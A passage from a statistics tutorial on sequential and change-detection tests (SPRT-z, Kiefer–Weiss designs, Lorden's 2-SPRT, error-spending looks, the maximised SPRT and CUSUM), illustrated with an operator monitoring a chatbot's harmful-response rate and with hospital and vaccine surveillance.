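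The test reduces the data to a z-score, the difference between the two group averages divided by its standard error. In large samples z follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Its mean is zero if the feature has no effect, and some value ψ if the feature has the smallest effect that would justify launching it. As the sample grows, so does ψ. Dividing one normal density by the other and taking the logarithm gives

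log λ = zψ − ψ²/2.

A two-sided version, which tests for effects in either direction, averages the likelihoods for +ψ and −ψ. Ho and Thomas use Wald's boundaries with targets of 5% for false alarms and 20% for misses, so the log ratio has to reach 2.77 or −1.56. They adapted the method from a sequential t-test that Hajnal published in 1961. In their benchmark, the exact formulas for that test took 15 to 38 times as long to evaluate, which matters when a platform updates thousands of measurements.

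People who use a product every day produce autocorrelated data. SPRT-z deals with this by giving each user a fixed observation window, such as seven days. When the window closes, the user enters the test with one final value, and the test ignores anything they do later. Each daily update therefore adds a separate group of users. An outage that affects everyone can still correlate their results, so independence between users remains an assumption. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to label each user's conversations once, after a week, instead of adding each response as it arrives.

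#### Choosing the maximum sample

If the test is still undecided at the limit, it accepts the null hypothesis. Ho and Thomas point out that truncating an ideal SPRT reduces its power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect, without raising its false-alarm rate. This default is cautious in a product experiment, where accepting the null hypothesis usually means not launching the feature, but in the chatbot example it leaves a possibly harmful model in service. The rule nearly doubles the miss rate in that example, from about 10% to 20%.

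If the data are too unreliable for a calculation, a team can simply choose a limit that suits the business, such as 28 days. Otherwise a procedure called scale-free horizon calibration finds the limit by simulation. It starts with the fixed sample size N and tries a larger maximum M. At that maximum, the expected z-score for a real effect is

ψ = 2.80 × √(M/N),

because a two-sided fixed-sample test with these targets has an expected z-score of 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80. The variance of the measurement cancels out, so the same method works for any metric. The program simulates thousands of random paths with this drift, checks them against both boundaries once a day, and counts how many reach the upper one first. If fewer than 80% do, it raises M, and if more do, it lowers it.

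The maximum number of observations has to exceed the fixed sample size, N, because the sequential boundary is harder to reach. At N observations, the ordinary test requires a z-score of 1.96, while two-sided SPRT-z requires about 2.64. In one set of simulations, the calibrated maximum was 1.6 to 1.8 times N.

#### Simulations and stress tests

Ho and Thomas tested the method on simulated user activity that included a few very active users. They ran 2,500 experiments for each combination of effect size and traffic level.

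| New users per day | False alarms | Power of SPRT-z | Power of the fixed-sample test | Average saving if there is no effect | Average saving at the target effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1% | 77% | 74% | 36% | 24% |
| 500 | 2.5% | 76% | 78% | 34% | 21% |
| 2,500 | 1.9% | 79% | 79% | 19% | 3% |

The savings shrink as the daily groups get larger because the test can stop only at the end of a day, when it may have used far more observations than it needed. SPRT-z used 3% more observations on average than the fixed sample when the true effect was half the target and the groups were largest.

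These false-alarm rates come from simulation because the theory doesn't exactly apply to SPRT-z, which estimates its variances, and in most cases its target effect size, from the data it is testing. Ho and Thomas therefore ran 17 stress tests. When both groups had the same distribution, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 3.5%, even with a sudden 50% rise in activity or a change in the share of users assigned to each group. Power was less robust. It fell to 12.8% when the results of a random 1% of users were multiplied by 25, though no other method in the comparison exceeded 33%.

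The false-alarm rate exceeded 5% in three scenarios where the groups had equal averages but differently shaped distributions, reaching 7.6%, 7.2% and 6.1%. Two model versions could differ in this way if one fails rarely but badly and the other often but mildly. Tighter boundaries brought the worst rate down to 3.7%, but power to detect a 10% rise fell to 68% and 59% in two of the scenarios, compared with 88% and 82% for a fixed-sample test of the same maximum size.

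A group sequential test, such as Pocock's, plans its looks at the data in advance. With both methods calibrated to the same error targets, SPRT-z used about 12% fewer observations on average than the group sequential test, but its maximum was 16,644 compared with 11,400. Given the same maximum, the group sequential test had 91% power and SPRT-z had 80%, but the group sequential test used about 50% more observations when there was no effect. An operator who mainly needs to limit the maximum number of observations might reasonably prefer a group sequential test.

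#### Results at Atlassian

Across the 46 experiments in the deployment data, the median experiment used 45.5% fewer observations than its fixed-sample plan required. Of the 46, 38 (83%) ended at the lower boundary, where the test stops without finding a worthwhile effect. This is consistent with published estimates that 70% to 90% of new features on large platforms have no significant benefit. A test that could stop early only for success would have missed most of these opportunities to stop. A monitor that could stop early only when it detected a problem would also miss most of its opportunities to stop if most of the models it checks are acceptable.

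Ten of the 46 experiments used more observations than planned, and the worst used 3.4 times as many. Horizon calibration only searches for limits up to twice the fixed sample size, so a limit set that way would have stopped that experiment early. All 46 crossed a boundary, so the results don't show how well the default decision at the limit performs. They also don't give an error rate, because nobody knows the true effects. The experiments' owners chose to use SPRT-z, so the savings may not carry over to other experiments.

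### Estimating the rate after the test has stopped

When a test concludes that the rate of harmful responses is too high, readers usually want to know how high it is. Dividing the number of harmful responses by the number reviewed gives a biased estimate, because a sequential test tends to stop when the sample is unrepresentative. It raises the alarm when harmful responses happen to cluster and accepts the model when they happen to be scarce.

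In the example without truncation, an alarm on the third harmful response gives an estimated rate of harmful responses of at least 3/22, or 13.6%. Acceptance after 111 harmless responses gives an estimate of zero. Averaged over all tests, the estimate is too high for bad models and too low for good ones. It is a little over 4% when the true rate is 3%, and about 0.8% when the true rate is 1%.

Ordinary confidence intervals fail for the same reason. Weng and Coad (2006), in *Corrected confidence intervals for secondary parameters following sequential tests*, note that a stopping rule leaves the likelihood function unchanged. The raw proportion is therefore still the maximum likelihood estimate, the rate under which the observed data are most probable. But it is biased, and the usual interval around it contains the true value less often than it should.

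#### The median-unbiased estimate

SPRT-z reports a corrected figure called the median-unbiased estimate, which is equally likely to be too high or too low. To calculate it, the analyst ranks every way the test could end. For the chatbot, acceptances rank lowest, with the earliest at the bottom. Undecided tests come next, ordered by their counts, and alarms rank highest, with the earliest at the top. The estimate is the rate at which a result ranking at least as high as the observed one has a probability of 50%.

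Suppose the test raises the alarm at response 120, on the fifth harmful response. The raw estimate is 5/120, or 4.2%. At a true rate of 3%, the chance of an alarm by response 120 is about 33%, and at 4% it is about 56%. The corrected estimate is the true rate at which this chance is 50%, which is about 3.7%.

Acceptance at response 111 with no harmful responses is the lowest possible result, so the calculation has to run from the other end of the ranking. The chance of this result at a rate p is (1 − p)¹¹¹, which is 50% when p is 0.62%. Setting this chance to 2.5% instead gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, 3.3%. The data are therefore compatible with the rate the operator considers unacceptable, even after 111 harmless responses in a row.

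Ho and Thomas find these probabilities by simulating paths for one candidate effect after another. With 100 users a day and a true effect of 10%, the correction reduced the median bias from 1.4 percentage points to 0.03. But it can't restore the information lost by stopping early. With 500 users a day, the average squared error of the corrected estimate was still more than twice that of the fixed-sample test.

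The correction can overcorrect when there are only a few looks. At 2,500 users a day, it turned an overestimate of 1.1 points into an underestimate of 1.2 points. The 95% intervals contained the true effect in 94% to 98% of these experiments, but coverage fell to 91.8% in a simulation with yes-or-no outcomes, a large effect and very few looks. Ho and Thomas advise against relying on the corrected figures in such cases. They also warn that each interval is valid only when the test stops, so an operator can't display it throughout the test.

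#### Other measurements from the same responses

Early stopping can also bias measurements that weren't used to decide when to stop. For example, an operator who tests for harmful responses might use the same sample to estimate how often the model reveals private information. Weng and Coad studied this problem for pairs of normally distributed measurements where the test monitors only one of the two. They found that, to a first approximation, the standardised bias in the unmonitored measurement is proportional to its correlation with the monitored one. If the two are uncorrelated, the unmonitored measurement needs no correction. Otherwise, their method moves the centre of its confidence interval and adjusts the width.

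A simpler remedy is to collect new data. Cosmic-ray physicists often search many catalogues and energy ranges before they find an apparent signal. BenZvi and colleagues explain that an unbiased test then requires discarding the data that suggested the signal and starting again with independent events. After an alarm, an operator can likewise review a fixed number of new responses and estimate the rate from those alone. If the true rate is 3%, the operator would need about 1,100 new responses to estimate it to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, which is more than five times as many as the test that raised the alarm uses on average.

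## Tests designed from the start to end in time

Truncating Wald's test at a limit leaves its boundaries unchanged until the last response. From 1957 on, statisticians designed tests whose boundaries account for the limit from the first observation.

### The Kiefer–Weiss problem

Wald's test has the smallest possible average length at 1% and 3%, but it can be slower than a fixed sample in between. In 1957 Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test, among all those that meet both error targets, has the smallest value of

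max over p of Eₚ[N],

the average length at whichever rate makes the test slowest. The general solution turned out to be "rather elusive", as Fauss, Poor and Zoubir (2026) put it in *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem*, and most work went into special cases and approximations.

Kiefer and Weiss also posed an easier problem, which is to minimise the average length at a single intermediate rate p*. Sometimes the resulting test has its longest average length at p*. It then solves the original problem too, because any other test with the same error limits takes at least as long on average at p*, so its worst case is at least as bad.

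Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, question the goal itself. At p* the chance of an alarm is about one half, so the test is "as useful as flipping a coin" there, and they consider its behaviour at p₀ and p₁ more important. But the chatbot's operator accepts either verdict when the rate is between 1% and 3%, and can't know beforehand whether the model's rate is in that range. If it is, a test that ends sooner still means less reviewing.

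### Armitage's and Anderson's boundaries

Peter Armitage's restricted procedures of 1957 test for a difference in either direction, as in a trial that compares two treatments on pairs of patients. Let Sₙ be the sum of the first n differences. The test stops at the first n for which

|Sₙ| ≥ a + bn or n = N.

The test must end because N is one of the boundaries, and if the test reaches it, the result is no difference. For normal data with unit variance, the two sloping lines are the upper boundaries of two Wald tests, one of a zero mean against a mean of δ and the other of a zero mean against −δ, which gives a slope b of δ/2. The designer chooses a and N together so that the error rates hold for all the boundaries combined.

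Armitage's lines move apart as the data accumulate. In 1960, T. W. Anderson studied straight lines that converge. In the symmetric case the test stops when

|Sₙ| ≥ c − dn,

and the sign of Sₙ decides the verdict. By n = c/d the right-hand side has fallen to zero, so any sum satisfies the condition.

Anderson's example has normal observations with unit variance, a mean of either −0.1 or +0.1, and 1% error targets. A fixed sample needs about 541 observations. Wald's test stops when |Sₙ| reaches 22.98, so at a true mean of zero it averages 22.98², or about 528. Converging lines with c = 39.1 and d = 0.05 also give 1% errors, and they do much better in the middle:

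| Test | Average at mean 0 | Average at mean ±0.1 | Longest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sample | 541 | 541 | 541 |
| Wald's test | 528 | 225 | no limit |
| Converging lines | 404 | 258 | 783 |

The figures for the two sequential tests do not account for overshoot. The test with converging lines needs 24% fewer observations than Wald's test at the midpoint and 15% more at the two design points.

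### Lorden's 2-SPRT

Gary Lorden, a student of Kiefer's, found a simple recipe for such boundaries in 1976, which Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024) describe in *Beyond boundaries*. His 2-SPRT runs two one-sided tests at once, each comparing an intermediate rate p* with one of the two original rates. After n responses, let

L₀ = log(likelihood of p* / likelihood of p₀) and L₁ = log(likelihood of p* / likelihood of p₁).

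The test raises the alarm when L₀ ≥ a₀, because the data then fit a rate of 1% badly, and accepts the model when L₁ ≥ a₁, because the data then fit a rate of 3% badly. It stops as soon as either condition is met.

Setting a₀ = log(1/α) and a₁ = log(1/β) guarantees both error targets, by Wald's argument about streams, but these thresholds are higher than necessary. If we ignore overshoot, each stream that ends in an alarm is 1/α times as probable at p* as at p₀, so the false-alarm rate is α times the chance of an alarm at p*. That chance is about one half, which makes the false-alarm rate about α/2. In Anderson's example, thresholds of log 50 are enough for 1% errors, and with p* at a mean of zero they produce exactly the lines in the table.

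To choose p*, the designer aims for both boundaries to be reached at about the same time when the true rate is p*. As *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) explains, this means solving

a₀ / I(p*, p₀) = a₁ / I(p*, p₁),

where I is the relative entropy. In the chatbot example, with the guaranteed thresholds log 20 and log 10, p* is about 1.89%. Writing k for the number of harmful responses, the rule becomes:

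- Raise the alarm if k ≥ 4.64 + 0.0140n.
- Accept the model if k ≤ 0.0240n − 4.86.

The acceptance line starts lower but climbs faster, and it meets the alarm line near n = 946. Beyond that point, every possible count satisfies one of the two conditions. Because counts are whole numbers, the test ends earlier, by response 910.

Wald's test raises an alarm if, at any point, the likelihood ratio of a 3% harmful-response rate to a 1% rate reaches 18. In the 2-SPRT, the required ratio starts at about 180 and falls steadily to 2 where the lines meet. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) describes this "successive reduction in confidence" as a feature of Kiefer–Weiss tests in general. The stricter start makes early decisions harder to reach. A model with no harmful responses passes after 203 responses, compared with 111 in Wald's test, and an alarm within the first 25 responses takes five harmful ones, compared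 with three within the first 22 in Wald's test.

The limit of 910 responses follows from the geometry of the lines, so it holds for any data, including data that break the assumptions behind the error rates. When the operator replays 55 prompts and the model always fails the last one, the 2-SPRT accepts the model at response 702, whereas Wald's test needs more than 18,000 responses to reach a verdict.

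*Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* reports a simulation of Wald's test and the 2-SPRT, each deciding whether normal data have a mean of 0 or 0.5, with 5% error targets and 20,000 runs for each true mean. With the guaranteed thresholds, the 2-SPRT was slower even at the midpoint between the two means, averaging 48.2 observations against 42.4 for Wald's test. With looser thresholds that matched the error rate Wald's test achieved, just under 4%, the 2-SPRT averaged 37.1 observations at the midpoint, and its longest run was 77 observations, against 384 for Wald's test. At the design points it was still slower, averaging about 27.0 observations against about 24.3. An operator who adopts the 2-SPRT for its speed therefore has to calibrate the thresholds rather than use the formulas.

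Lorden proved that the gap between his test's average length at p* and the smallest possible average length shrinks to zero as the error targets tighten. The gap can also be small at ordinary targets. In another example in *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime*, the 2-SPRT averaged 31.3 observations at the midpoint, compared with 31.0 for a numerically optimised test. In 1981, Tze Leung Lai proved a weaker form of the result for dependent data whose log ratios grow at a steady rate in the long run, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025).

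### Computing the best boundaries backwards

A computer can find the optimal boundaries for yes-or-no data by backward induction, which starts at the last response the test allows and works back to the first. Novikov and colleagues assign a loss of one unit to each response, w₀ to a false alarm and w₁ to a miss, and look for the rule with the lowest total loss. After n responses, k of them harmful, the likelihood of rate p is gₚ = pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

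1. At the limit H, the test has to choose. For each count k, record the cheaper error: U(H, k) = min{w₀g at p₀, w₁g at p₁}.
2. One response earlier, add the option of continuing: U(n, k) = min{w₀g at p₀, w₁g at p₁, g at p* + U(n + 1, k) + U(n + 1, k + 1)}.
3. Repeat back to the first response. Wherever the third term is smallest, the test continues. Elsewhere it stops and gives the verdict with the smaller of the other two terms.
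4. Adjust w₀ and w₁ until the error rates match the targets, and adjust p* until the test is slowest there.

The limit H need not be arbitrary, because the optimal test has a natural end. If w₀g at p₀ is less than g at p*, the expected loss from a false alarm is smaller than the loss from even one more response, so the test should stop. The same holds for misses. Novikov and Farkhshatov show that these two conditions give converging straight lines. They are Lorden's lines with thresholds log w₀ and log w₁, and the optimal test always stops before they meet.

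Novikov and colleagues compared the result with Wald's test for rates of 5% and 15%:

| Error targets | Test | Average at p* | 99% of runs end by | Longest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Fixed sample | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| 5% | Wald's test | 72 | 269 | no limit |
| 5% | Optimal test | 65 | 134 | 182 |
| 0.1% | Fixed sample | 322 | 322 | 322 |
| 0.1% | Wald's test | 388 | 1,502 | no limit |
| 0.1% | Optimal test | 246 | 397 | 465 |

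At error rates of 5%, the average run is modestly shorter. Long runs shrink far more, by half at 5% and by almost three quarters at 0.1%.

How many more observations the optimal test needs than Wald's test at the design rates depends on the targets for false alarms and misses. In Novikov and Farkhshatov's example, with sets of three trials and design success rates of 5% and 8%, the optimal test took 5% to 6% more observations when both targets were 5%, and 16% to 18% more when both were 0.1%. With very unequal targets, 10% for false alarms and 0.05% for misses, it took 3% more at the lower rate and 22% more at the higher one. An operator with such targets who mostly wants to catch bad models quickly has reason to stay with Wald's test.

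Bartroff and Tartakovsky state that nobody has yet found a strictly optimal test for the Kiefer–Weiss problem. These tables are compatible with that because Novikov and colleagues' solution is numerical. In every case they computed, the test's worst average matched its average at p* to within the precision of the calculation, but they are pessimistic about proving that it always will.

#### How low the maximum can go

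The optimal test can take up to 182 observations, while a fixed-sample test needs 93. Another design could lower that maximum, but not much below 93, because a test that always stops by response H can't have better error rates than the best fixed test on all H responses. A test can save some observations without exceeding the fixed sample size by stopping once the remaining responses can't change the verdict, as when the eighth harmful response arrives early. Larger savings usually require a higher maximum.

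Fauss and colleagues go further by limiting the test's average length under every possible distribution of the data, including ones with dependent observations and ones that produce a single fixed sequence. If the stopping rule involves no randomness, the length on each sequence is fixed, so the limit on the average applies to every run. Stopping early then can't reduce the error rates, so no such test has lower error rates than a fixed-sample test. A rule that sometimes stops at random can have lower error rates, because it can use the observations saved on some runs to lengthen others. An operator may find it hard to defend a verdict that depended partly on a random number.

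### Planned looks with an error budget

Reviewers often label responses in batches. A test that can stop only at the end of a batch is a group sequential test, like Pocock's. Its error rates and distribution of lengths differ from those of a test that can stop after every response.

Pocock's version uses the same significance level at every look. A more flexible version sets a schedule for how much of the 5% false-alarm allowance can be used by each look. At each look, the analyst finds the lowest alarm threshold that keeps the total chance of a false alarm so far within that look's limit. The analyst computes these probabilities with the recursion for truncated tests, applying the stopping check only at the looks.

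Suppose the chatbot's operator looks after every 100 responses, up to 400, and releases 1.25% of the budget each time. The Poisson approximation gives:

| Responses reviewed | Budget released so far | Raise the alarm if harmful responses number at least | False-alarm probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.25% | 5 | 0.4% |
| 200 | 2.5% | 6 | 1.8% |
| 300 | 3.75% | 8 | 2.3% |
| 400 | 5% | 9 | 3.4% |

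The miss rate at 3% is about 14%, compared with 20% for Wald's test cut off at 400 with a default to "acceptable"; the false-alarm rates are nearly the same. The average length is about 254 responses at 3% but 396 at 1%, because this design can stop early only to raise an alarm. A second budget, for misses, would allow early acceptance. If the operator promises to stop whenever the count falls below the acceptance boundary, the alarm thresholds can be slightly lower. If the boundary is only advisory ("non-binding"), the thresholds have to stay as they are, and the false-alarm guarantee holds even if the operator ignores the boundary.

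The operator can move a look, for instance from 200 responses to 230, by reading the released budget off the schedule at the new point. The decision to move it must not depend on the count of harmful responses so far, because adding a look when the count has just jumped means testing at the moment most likely to produce a false alarm.

Each group of observations also has its own cost, such as assembling a review team. Novikov (2022), in *Group sequential hypothesis tests with variable group sizes*, includes this cost in the backward induction and uses the calculation to choose the size of the next group from the likelihood ratio so far. The boundaries again narrow towards the limit. But no known theorem guarantees that a single grouped test has the lowest average cost under both hypotheses, as Wald's test does for single observations, so the designer has to choose how much weight to give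 each hypothesis.

### The maximised SPRT

All the tests so far that compare 1% with 3% depend on the choice of 3%. Vaccine regulators have trouble making such a choice, since an unexpected side effect might double the background rate of an illness or multiply it by ten. The maximised SPRT, which Martin Kulldorff and colleagues published in 2011 for drug and vaccine safety, avoids fixing the alternative in advance by comparing the acceptable rate with whichever higher rate fits the data best.

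For rare events, let μ be the number expected at the acceptable rate, which is 0.01n for the chatbot. If the observed number k exceeds μ, the log likelihood ratio at the best-fitting rate is

k log(k/μ) − k + μ,

and otherwise it is zero. The test raises the alarm when this quantity reaches a critical value. There is no lower boundary, so surveillance continues until there is an alarm or until μ reaches a preset upper limit.

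The designer has to compute the critical value for the chosen limit, because Wald's simple formula doesn't apply. His proof assumes a single fixed alternative, under which the probabilities of all the streams that end in an alarm add up to at most one. Here the alternative changes from stream to stream, so the total can exceed one. With a limit of 400 responses, or four expected harmful ones, a critical value of about 3.245 keeps the false-alarm rate at roughly 5%, whereas log 20, or about 3.0, would be too low.

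| Harmful responses | Wald's test: alarm if within the first | Maximised SPRT: alarm if within the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 |
| 2 | – | 15 |
| 3 | 22 | 43 |
| 4 | 77 | 79 |
| 5 | 132 | 122 |

The maximised test reacts sooner to small early clusters, which a very high rate would explain well, and later to the slow accumulation typical of a 3% rate. If the first response is harmful, the test raises the alarm immediately, and this possibility alone uses up one percentage point of the false-alarm allowance. The miss rate is about 19% when the true rate is 3%, compared with 14% for the four planned looks, and well under 1% when the true rate is 5%. An operator could avoid alarms on one or two responses by requiring a minimum count and then recomputing the critical value.

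### Going past the limit

The designs differ in what the operator must settle beforehand and in what remains valid if monitoring continues after the planned end.

| Design | Settled in advance | At the planned end | If monitoring continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armitage's restricted procedure | Effect size, error targets, N | Reports no difference | False alarms increase, up to a ceiling |
| Converging lines, 2-SPRT, backward induction | Both rates and both error targets | A verdict has always been reached | There is no boundary left to use |
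| Planned looks with a budget | Spending schedule, maximum sample | No alarm | Further looks need unspent budget |
| Maximised SPRT | Acceptable rate, false-alarm target, upper limit | No alarm | False alarms increase towards certainty |

Armitage's lines keep moving outwards, so for normal data with no difference, the chance that the sum crosses either line is at most 2e^(−2ab), however long the trial lasts. The maximised SPRT keeps a constant critical value, and by the law of the iterated logarithm its statistic eventually passes any constant. The statistic grows slowly, but the guarantee holds only up to the chosen upper limit, so an operator who might want to watch 800 responses should use the larger critical value for 800 from the beginning.

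Whether a test with planned looks can be extended depends on how much of its allowed false-alarm rate is unused. In the example above, whole-number thresholds leave about 1.6 percentage points unused. That is enough to add a fifth look at 500 responses with an alarm at ten, which brings the false-alarm rate to 4.7% and leaves almost no room for further looks. Adding a sixth look to Pocock's five at the same 1.58% level would raise the overall rate from 5% to about 5.5%.

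The remaining option is to start a new test from zero each time the old one accepts the model. Each run has its stated error rates, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of runs. For the four-look design on a model at 1%, it would be about 29% over ten runs.

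## When the rate changes while it is being watched

An SPRT assumes that the rate of harmful responses is constant, so its result no longer applies if the provider updates the model the next day.

### Two tests that miss a late change

If the chatbot's first 111 responses are all harmless, the two-sided test accepts the model and ends, so it can't detect a later rise in the rate of harmful responses to 3%, or even 30%. The test is also likely to miss a change just before it ends. After 100 harmless responses, the log ratio is −2.04, close to the lower boundary of −2.25. If the rate jumps to 3% at that point, the test still accepts the model about 80% of the time, compared with the intended 10%.

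If the operator removes the lower boundary and leaves the test running, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most 1 in 18. But while the model's rate of harmful responses is 1%, the log ratio falls by an average of 0.0092 per response, so after 10,000 responses it is near −92. If the rate then rises to 3%, the log ratio climbs by an average of only 0.0132 per response and needs about 7,200 more responses to reach the alarm boundary at 2.89. The model would produce more than 200 harmful responses in that time. Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2012), in *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation*, warn hospital regulators about charts that "build up credit" in this way and become insensitive to recent changes.

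### From restarted tests to CUSUM

A simple remedy is to restart the two-sided test each time it accepts the model. The average gap between false alarms is then the average test length divided by the chance of a false alarm in each test. At a 1% rate, this is about 216/0.05, or 4,300 responses. With overshoot included, it is 225/0.035, or about 6,400 responses.

If the rate rises to 3% just as a new test begins, the alarm comes after about 230 responses on average, including the extra time when a test wrongly accepts the model and another has to start. The average delay is longer if the change comes when the current test is partway to acceptance, because the log ratio must first climb back to zero. It is longest, at about 275 responses, when the log ratio is around −1.3 at the time of the change.

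A new test started at that moment would begin at zero, 1.3 ahead of the old one. Both would add the same amount for every later response, so the new test could never reach the alarm boundary after the old one. The operator therefore loses nothing in speed by abandoning a test as soon as its log ratio falls below zero. In 1954 the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page proposed a procedure that does this, now called the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM. It updates one number after each response,

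gₙ = max(0, gₙ₋₁ + sₙ),

where g₀ = 0 and sₙ is the amount that response n adds to the log ratio in Wald's test. The alarm goes off when gₙ reaches a threshold h. *Change Detection Algorithms* describes this as a repeated SPRT with its lower boundary at zero. Page chose zero on intuitive grounds, and others later proved that the choice was optimal.

CUSUM restarts more often than the repeated SPRT, so it needs a higher alarm threshold to keep false alarms equally rare. If it raises the alarm at a likelihood ratio of 18, it gives a false alarm every 2,400 responses or so on average while the rate is 1%. Raising the threshold to 44 (h = 3.78) brings that interval back to about 6,400. The average delay after a rise to 3% is then at most about 245 responses, compared with 275 for the repeated SPRT.

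The operator can also run this version by counting. CUSUM raises the alarm as soon as any 33 consecutive responses contain four harmful ones, any 88 contain five, any 143 contain six, and so on. The number of harmless responses that came before them doesn't matter.

### Time to false alarm and detection delay

A CUSUM that runs long enough will eventually raise a false alarm, so statisticians use the average time to false alarm instead of the lifetime false-alarm probability. This average, also called the average run length, is the expected number of observations before an alarm if the rate never changes. The waiting time is roughly exponential, so if the average is 6,400 responses, there is about a 14% chance of a false alarm within the first 1,000 and a 63% chance within the first 6,400.

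The detection delay is the number of observations between the change and the alarm. It can depend on when the change happens and on the data before it, so summarising it in a single figure requires a convention. Pollak's *Optimal Detection of a Change in Distribution* averages the delay over streams that have not yet raised a false alarm. Lorden's *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (1971) also allows for the least favourable data before the change. For CUSUM, those data leave g at zero, its minimum.

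Polunchenko, Sokolov and Du (2013), in *Quickest Change-Point Detection*, call such worst-case criteria minimax and contrast them with Bayesian criteria, which require a probability distribution for the time of the change. An operator who knows when updates are due could supply that distribution, but a provider may also change a model without notice.

#### Lorden's results

Lorden showed how to turn a one-sided test into a change detector. The operator starts a new copy of the test at every observation and raises the alarm when any copy does. If each copy has a false-alarm probability of at most α, the average time to false alarm is at least 1/α. CUSUM is this procedure with Wald's likelihood ratio, so a threshold of B guarantees an average of at least B responses before a false alarm. This bound is very loose when the event is rare, because neighbouring copies share most of their data and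 tend to raise false alarms together. In the example, the bound is 44 responses and the actual average is about 6,400.

He also proved that if a procedure's average time to false alarm is γ, its worst-case average delay can't be much less than

log γ / I

when γ is very large, where I is the average upward step after the change, 0.0132 in the example. CUSUM achieves this limit. At γ = 6,400 the formula gives about 670 responses, well above CUSUM's actual 245, because it omits a constant that matters at ordinary values of γ. It is more useful for comparing designs. Doubling the average time to false alarm adds log 2/0.0132, or about 53 responses, to the delay. Later work strengthened the result. As Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, explain, CUSUM has exactly the smallest possible worst-case delay by Lorden's definition if both distributions are known and the operator calibrates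 the threshold to the required average time to false alarm.

Mei (2006), in *Sequential change-point detection when unknown parameters are present in the pre-change distribution*, instead fixes the detection delay and looks for the procedure with the fewest false alarms. This suits an operator who has promised to catch a rise to 3% within an average of, say, 300 responses.

#### Why the lifetime error rate can't stay at 5%

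No monitor can keep its lifetime false-alarm probability at 5% and also react quickly to a change at any time. Suppose that, whenever the rate rises to 3%, a monitor that is still running has at least a 50% chance of raising the alarm within 250 responses. Any sequence of responses that can occur at 3% can also occur at 1%, though it may be much less likely. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which identifies the most efficient test on a fixed sample, the monitor must therefore have at least a 0.6% chance of a false alarm in each block of 250 responses while the rate is still 1%. After nine blocks, or 2,250 responses, the overall probability of a false alarm has reached 5%.

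A lifetime guarantee is still possible if the monitor detects changes more slowly the longer it runs. Shin and colleagues describe a version that gives each new copy of the test a weight below one, with the weights adding up to at most one. For instance, the copy that starts at response j could have the weight 1/(j(j + 1)), with an alarm when a weighted likelihood ratio reaches 20. The copy that starts at response 10,000 needs an unweighted ratio of about two billion, which takes about 1,600 responses at 3%. The copy that starts at response one million would take about 2,300. The delay grows with the logarithm of the time of the change. These delays are far shorter than the one-sided test's 7,200 responses but far longer than CUSUM's.

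#### Many monitors at once

The average time to false alarm has to be longer when one team watches many streams. If the operator ran the example's CUSUM separately on 100 groups of users, one group or another would have a false alarm about every 64 responses per group.

England's healthcare regulator faced this problem on a larger scale, with potentially about 200,000 CUSUMs covering around 1,200 patient groups in each of 160 hospital trusts. The system produced about 30 alerts a quarter. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that the regulator considered 85 alerts between August 2007 and July 2008 and pursued 42 of them with the trusts. In 2009–10, about 30% of the alerts it handled led a hospital to adopt an improvement plan.

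The regulator also had to decide which explanations to believe, because poor care and bad records can trigger the same statistical alarm. Mid Staffordshire, a hospital trust, had been triggering alerts since mid-2007 and repeatedly attributed them to how it coded its data. An investigation that began in March 2008 found sustained excess mortality.

### Abrupt change and slow drift

CUSUM's optimality applies to an abrupt change from one known rate to another. If the new rate differs from the one in the design, the test still works but the delay changes. With rates of 1% and 3% in the design and an alarm threshold of 44, the approximate averages are:

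| Rate from now on | Average number of responses until an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 6,400 |
| 1.5% | 1,400 |
| 2% | 600 |
| 3% | 245 |
| 5% | 105 |

The 1% row gives the average time to a false alarm, and the other rows give the delay in detecting a change that occurs when g is at zero.

A slow drift has no single moment of change. Suppose the rate climbs from 1% by 0.1 percentage points every 1,000 responses. Judging from the averages in the table, the chance of an alarm before the rate reaches 1.5% is roughly 80%. If the rate stayed at 1%, the chance over the same 5,000 responses would be 54%, so an alarm in that period is only weak evidence of drift.

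Drift is much harder to detect if the acceptable rate moves too. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe monitoring each hospital against its own past, using a baseline that the analyst keeps updating from a moving window of data. If the chatbot's operator estimated the acceptable rate from the latest 2,000 responses, the baseline would trail the true rate by only about 0.1 percentage points, so the test would still be comparing two nearly equal rates as the true rate rose to 3%. The regulator's methods also include comparing each hospital with all the others, or with a level that is just tolerable. The chatbot's operator can similarly set a fixed limit of 1%.

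*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists changes in prompts, users, retrieved documents and the model itself as reasons a deployed system's behaviour can shift. Some of these changes make the model's tasks harder without making the model less safe.

### Variation that the operator can predict

Suppose 5% of the chatbot's prompts concern dangerous subjects, and the model responds harmfully to 10% of these and 0.5% of the rest. The overall rate of harmful responses is about 1%. If a news event raises the share of dangerous subjects to 20%, the overall rate rises to 2.4%, although the rate for each kind of prompt has not changed. An ordinary CUSUM would probably raise an alarm within several hundred responses.

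Surgeons have the same problem, because their patients differ in risk. A risk-adjusted SPRT gives each patient an expected probability of death, pₜ, from characteristics known before the operation. The null hypothesis is that these probabilities are correct. The alternative is that the odds of death, pₜ/(1 − pₜ), are R times as high for every patient, which makes the probability of death Rpₜ/(1 − pₜ + Rpₜ). Each patient therefore multiplies the likelihood ratio by one of two factors:

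- R/(1 − pₜ + Rpₜ) if the patient dies
- 1/(1 − pₜ + Rpₜ) if the patient survives

If every case has an expected rate of 1%, an R of 3.06 reproduces the chatbot test's factors of 3 and 0.98. With the two kinds of prompt, a harmful response multiplies the ratio by 3.03 if the prompt is ordinary and by 2.54 if it is dangerous. A harmless response multiplies it by 0.99 and 0.83 respectively, so one harmless response to a dangerous prompt offsets as much evidence as 18 harmless responses to ordinary prompts.

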